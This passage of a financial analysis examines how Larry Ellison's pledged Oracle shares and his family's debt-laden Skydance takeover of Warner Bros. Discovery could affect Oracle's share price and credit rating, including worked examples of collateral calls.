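Any one of these would more than double S&P's margin of 0.1. Oracle could also ask more customers to supply their own chips, which would reduce its spending without delaying its data centres. Or it could sell a business such as Cerner, its medical-records company.

Selling shares is the quickest method, but Oracle has already reached the fundraising limit it promised shareholders, so it would have to break that promise to meet its commitment to lenders.

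## The Ellison family's media deals and Oracle's shares

Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle and owns more than a third of it. He is also a main backer of the Hollywood company run by his son David, and he has pledged about 36% of his Oracle shares as security for personal loans. Oracle owes nothing on the family's media deals. But its share price affects both how much support Ellison can give his son's company and how much Oracle can raise by selling shares to protect its credit rating.

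### From Paramount to Warner Bros. Discovery

In August 2025 David Ellison's film company, Skydance, completed its $8 billion purchase of Paramount, which owns the Paramount film studio and the CBS television network. The merged company, Paramount Skydance, then pursued the much larger Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN. When Warner agreed in December to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix instead, Paramount went directly to Warner's shareholders and offered $30 a share in cash for the whole company, or $108 billion including debt.

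Bank of America, Citigroup and the investment firm Apollo agreed to lend the money for the bid, Fortune (2025) reported. Larry Ellison and the investment firm RedBird Capital Partners promised to cover $40.7 billion of equity if other investors did not provide it. The investors at that point included state funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, as well as Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law.

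Warner's board objected because Ellison's share of the money was to come from a family trust he could revoke. It called the funding "illusory", according to Fortune (2025). On 22 December Ellison gave an irrevocable personal guarantee for $40.4 billion of the equity and for any damages claims against Paramount. Bloomberg's *WBD Up on Ellison’s $40.4b Guarantee for Paramount’s Offer* (2025) reported that he also agreed not to revoke the trust, or transfer its assets in a way that harmed the bid, while the deal was pending.

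Netflix withdrew from the bidding for Warner Bros in February 2026, after Paramount raised its offer to $31 a share. In July, a dozen states sued to block the merger, and they settled in September. The purchase closed on 6 October, and the combined company took the name Skydance. *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) put the price at $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with Warner's debt.

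Skydance sold $47 billion of new shares at $12 each as part of the deal. *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that the Ellisons invested about $17 billion. Other investors therefore put in about $30 billion, and the family had to provide much less than Ellison had guaranteed. The guarantee covered money needed to complete the purchase, so the closing should have ended most of his obligation. But by 21 October Skydance's shares were trading 41% below $12, which left the family with a paper loss of about $7 billion.

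The rest of the money was borrowed, some of it at yields of nearly 9%. Fischer (2026), in *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance*, reported $52 billion of new debt and cited Fitch's total of $87.5 billion, which includes Warner's existing debt. Skydance's debt minus its cash was nearly $80 billion in early November.

### What S&P expects of the family

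Fitch cut Paramount to junk in March 2026, a few days after the merger agreement. TheWrap's *Paramount Downgraded to Junk Status by Fitch* reported that Fitch and S&P warned that leverage would be "materially elevated" once the deal closed. When it did, Fitch lowered the rating again, to BB.

S&P said in advance that it would also lower its rating to BB. It said it was limiting the cut to one notch because the Ellison family had committed to reducing the company's debt, TheWrap reported. The family aimed to bring net debt below 3.75 times EBITDA by 2028 and 3 times by 2029, and promised "to take all steps necessary" to do so.

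That promise is demanding given S&P's forecasts, which put leverage at about 7.6 times EBITDA in 2026 and 2027, and 5.1 times in 2028. If Skydance still had $80 billion of net debt in 2028, leverage of 5.1 would imply EBITDA of about $15.7 billion. At 3.75 times EBITDA, the company could owe only about $59 billion, so it would have to repay another $21 billion. This estimate is rough, because S&P may count as debt some obligations that the family's targets exclude.

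The family might not have to provide that money. Skydance could sell assets, cut costs further or find other investors. But the experts interviewed in Manfredi's *Can Skydance Escape Its $80 Billion Debt Burden?* (2026) doubted that the company could meet its financial targets without such measures. If those measures fell short, S&P would expect the Ellisons to act, and most of Larry Ellison's wealth is in Oracle shares.

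### How many Oracle shares Ellison has pledged

Oracle's annual proxy statement to shareholders discloses how many shares its directors own. The 2026 statement, quoted by Ehsan, shows that on 21 September Ellison owned 1,158,375,174 shares, or 38.2% of the company. He had pledged 413 million of them to lenders. The table applies those numbers to three share prices.

| Oracle share price | Whole holding | Pledged shares | Unpledged shares |
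|---|---|---|---|
| About $345 (September 2025 peak) | $400 billion | $142 billion | $257 billion |
| About $124 (July 2026) | $144 billion | $51 billion | $92 billion |
| $101.19 (20 November 2026) | $117 billion | $42 billion | $75 billion |

Ellison has seldom sold Oracle shares. He borrows against them instead, which lets him avoid capital gains tax and keep his voting power. In September 2026 he cancelled a plan to sell up to 50 million shares, worth about $7.5 billion, before selling any, according to Business Standard's *Larry Ellison cancels plan to sell Oracle stock* (2026). Tiarsmith (2026), in *Larry Ellison Cancels Plan To Sell $7.5 Billion In Oracle Stock*, reported that he cancelled it a day after it became public. Oracle gave no reason for the cancellation.

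The number of pledged shares rose by about 25% in the year to September 2025, to 346 million, and by another 19% in the following year. Oracle's share price was climbing during most of the first year, so that increase probably reflected new borrowing. In the second year, Ellison may have borrowed more, or his banks may have asked for more shares because each one was worth less.

The pledges also don't show how much Ellison owes. The Wall Street Journal warned that pledged shares may indicate how much an executive could borrow, not how much he has borrowed, according to Oninvest, a financial news site. The Journal also reported in October that Ellison had pledged Tesla and SpaceX shares to help pay for the Warner deal. The number of those shares, the size of the loans and the names of the lenders are not public.

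### Why Skydance's debts are not Oracle's

Skydance and Oracle are separate companies, and Skydance's lenders have no claim on Oracle. According to the proxy statement, Ellison's personal loans were "only used to fund outside personal business ventures". If he failed to repay them, his banks could take and sell the pledged shares, but they could not make Oracle pay.

Oracle's downgrade did not put Ellison in default on his loans. Lenders who hold shares as security watch the share price more closely than the company's credit rating. However, the terms of his loans are private and could include a condition about the rating.

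Even a forced sale of Ellison's shares would not change Oracle's debt or cash, because existing shares would pass to new investors. Oracle's own share sales do bring in cash, but they also increase the number of shares, which has reduced Ellison's stake from about 40% to 37% since June.

Oracle's share price is the economic link between the Ellison family's media deals and the company. If the price falls far enough, Ellison's lenders can demand more collateral or repayment, and he may have to sell shares to satisfy them. His sales could push the price down further, and Oracle would then have to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money.

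Dubitsky argues that Ellison's commitment to Skydance and Oracle's need for equity could produce a "mutually reinforcing downward spiral" in Oracle's shares. He calls the commitment a promise to the rating agencies, which fits S&P's explanation of its Skydance rating. How likely such a spiral is depends on how much Ellison has borrowed and how far the price would fall if he sold shares.

### A worked example of a collateral call

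The limit on how much Ellison's banks will lend against his pledged Oracle shares is not public. If it were half the shares' value, his 413 million pledged shares would have supported a loan of up to about $28 billion on 25 September, when the shares closed at $137.10. The table shows what would happen with a loan of that size and with two smaller ones.

| Loan | Share price at which the banks would want more | Extra shares needed at $101.19 | Share price at which he would have pledged everything |
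|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $48 | None | $17 |
| $20 billion | $97 | None | $35 |
| $28 billion | $136 | 140 million | $48 |

If Ellison had taken the largest loan, by 20 November he would already have had to pledge another 140 million shares or repay part of the loan. He had about 745 million unpledged shares. With the smallest loan, Oracle's shares could lose half their November value before his banks asked for more shares or repayment.

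Now suppose he owes $20 billion and the price falls to $80. His pledged shares are worth $33 billion, which supports a loan of only $16.5 billion. He could satisfy the banks by pledging another 87 million shares, so falling prices need not force anyone to sell while he has plenty of unpledged shares.

If he could not or would not pledge more, he could sell some of the pledged shares and use the money to reduce the loan. He would also have to sell 87 million:

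- The sale raises almost $7 billion and reduces the loan to about $13 billion.
- The remaining 326 million pledged shares are worth about $26 billion, twice the loan.
- If the sale pushes the price down by 10%, to $72, he has to sell another 36 million shares.
- If that sale has a proportional effect on the price, the next round is about 13 million shares, and the selling soon fades.

The result is much worse if selling 87 million shares lowers the price by 20%, because the second round of sales would then be about 82 million shares, almost as large as the first.

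Oracle's own share sale on 2 November was almost exactly the same size. The shares fell 17.5% between 28 October and that day, but this probably overstates the effect of the sale, because part of the fall came before the announcement. But forced selling by Oracle's co-founder might alarm investors more than a sale by the company, which received the cash.

The spiral would have a limited effect on Oracle's finances. To raise $10 billion, Oracle would need to issue 125 million shares at $80 each, or 139 million at $72. The extra 14 million shares amount to less than 0.5% of the company, which would hurt shareholders slightly but hardly threaten lenders. The danger would be greater if Oracle and Ellison both needed to sell shares when there were few buyers, and Oracle could not raise the money at any reasonable price.

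If Oracle really has finished raising money for its current expansion, Ellison's troubles would lower its share price without making its fundraising harder, so only half of the supposed spiral would occur. The argument for a spiral is stronger if Oracle needs more money.

### Whether the holding is large enough

The main reply to Dubitsky is that Ellison owns far more than he has committed. In a December 2025 article republished by The Edge Singapore, Bloomberg estimated his fortune at more than $252 billion and judged that he could afford his part of the Warner bid "many times over". His unpledged Oracle shares were then worth $161 billion, about four times his guarantee.

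Oracle's share price has roughly halved since then, but so has the size of the commitment. At the 20 November price, Larry Ellison's unpledged shares were worth more than four times the $17 billion that the family invested in Skydance, and more than three times the estimated $21 billion gap in Skydance's debt target. He kept almost all of his holding while Oracle's share price fell by about 60% from its September 2025 peak to late September 2026.

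These comparisons make his finances look somewhat stronger than they are, because he could not sell $75 billion of shares at the market price. A sale of that size would be more than seven times Oracle's November offering, and he would owe capital gains tax. Bloomberg's *Ellison’s Pledge to Backstop Paramount Bid Would Reshape Fortune* (2025) warned that the guarantee might force him to reduce his Oracle holding and move much of his wealth into a heavily indebted media company. So far he seems to have avoided that by taking out loans, which he will have to repay.

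His other collateral may not help much in a slump. SpaceX also depends heavily on AI, so its shares could fall along with Oracle's if investors lost confidence in AI. Banks holding Oracle, SpaceX and Tesla shares as collateral might then all ask for more at once.

S&P's ratings of Oracle and Skydance also both depend partly on Oracle's shares. S&P is relying on Oracle to sell new shares if necessary, and on the Ellison family to reduce Skydance's debt. Each promise is believable on its own, but in an AI slump Oracle might be trying to sell new shares while Ellison was selling or pledging existing ones to help Skydance. This is the best version of Dubitsky's argument, though it applies to a severe slump rather than the situation in early December 2026.

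### What Oracle's other shareholders cannot see

Skydance's investors are now also concerned about Ellison's borrowing. In *Tick Tick*, Atkinson (2026) listed Ellison's Oracle stake and his "massive debt exposure" among the risks to the new company. Oracle's other shareholders face the risk that Ellison's lenders could sell a large block of the shares he has pledged, about 13% of the company, for reasons unrelated to Oracle's business.

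Oracle's board says in the proxy statement that Ellison, who owns more than a third of the company, can repay his loans without using the pledged shares. The board may well be right, but it does not publish the size of the loans, the repayment dates or the share prices at which his banks could demand more collateral, so shareholders have to trust its judgement.

The dividend creates a more immediate conflict of interest. At the current $2 a share, Ellison, Oracle's largest shareholder, receives about $2.3 billion a year before tax, enough to pay 6% interest on a $38 billion loan. Suspending the dividend to protect Oracle's credit rating would take away cash he may need to pay his own lenders.
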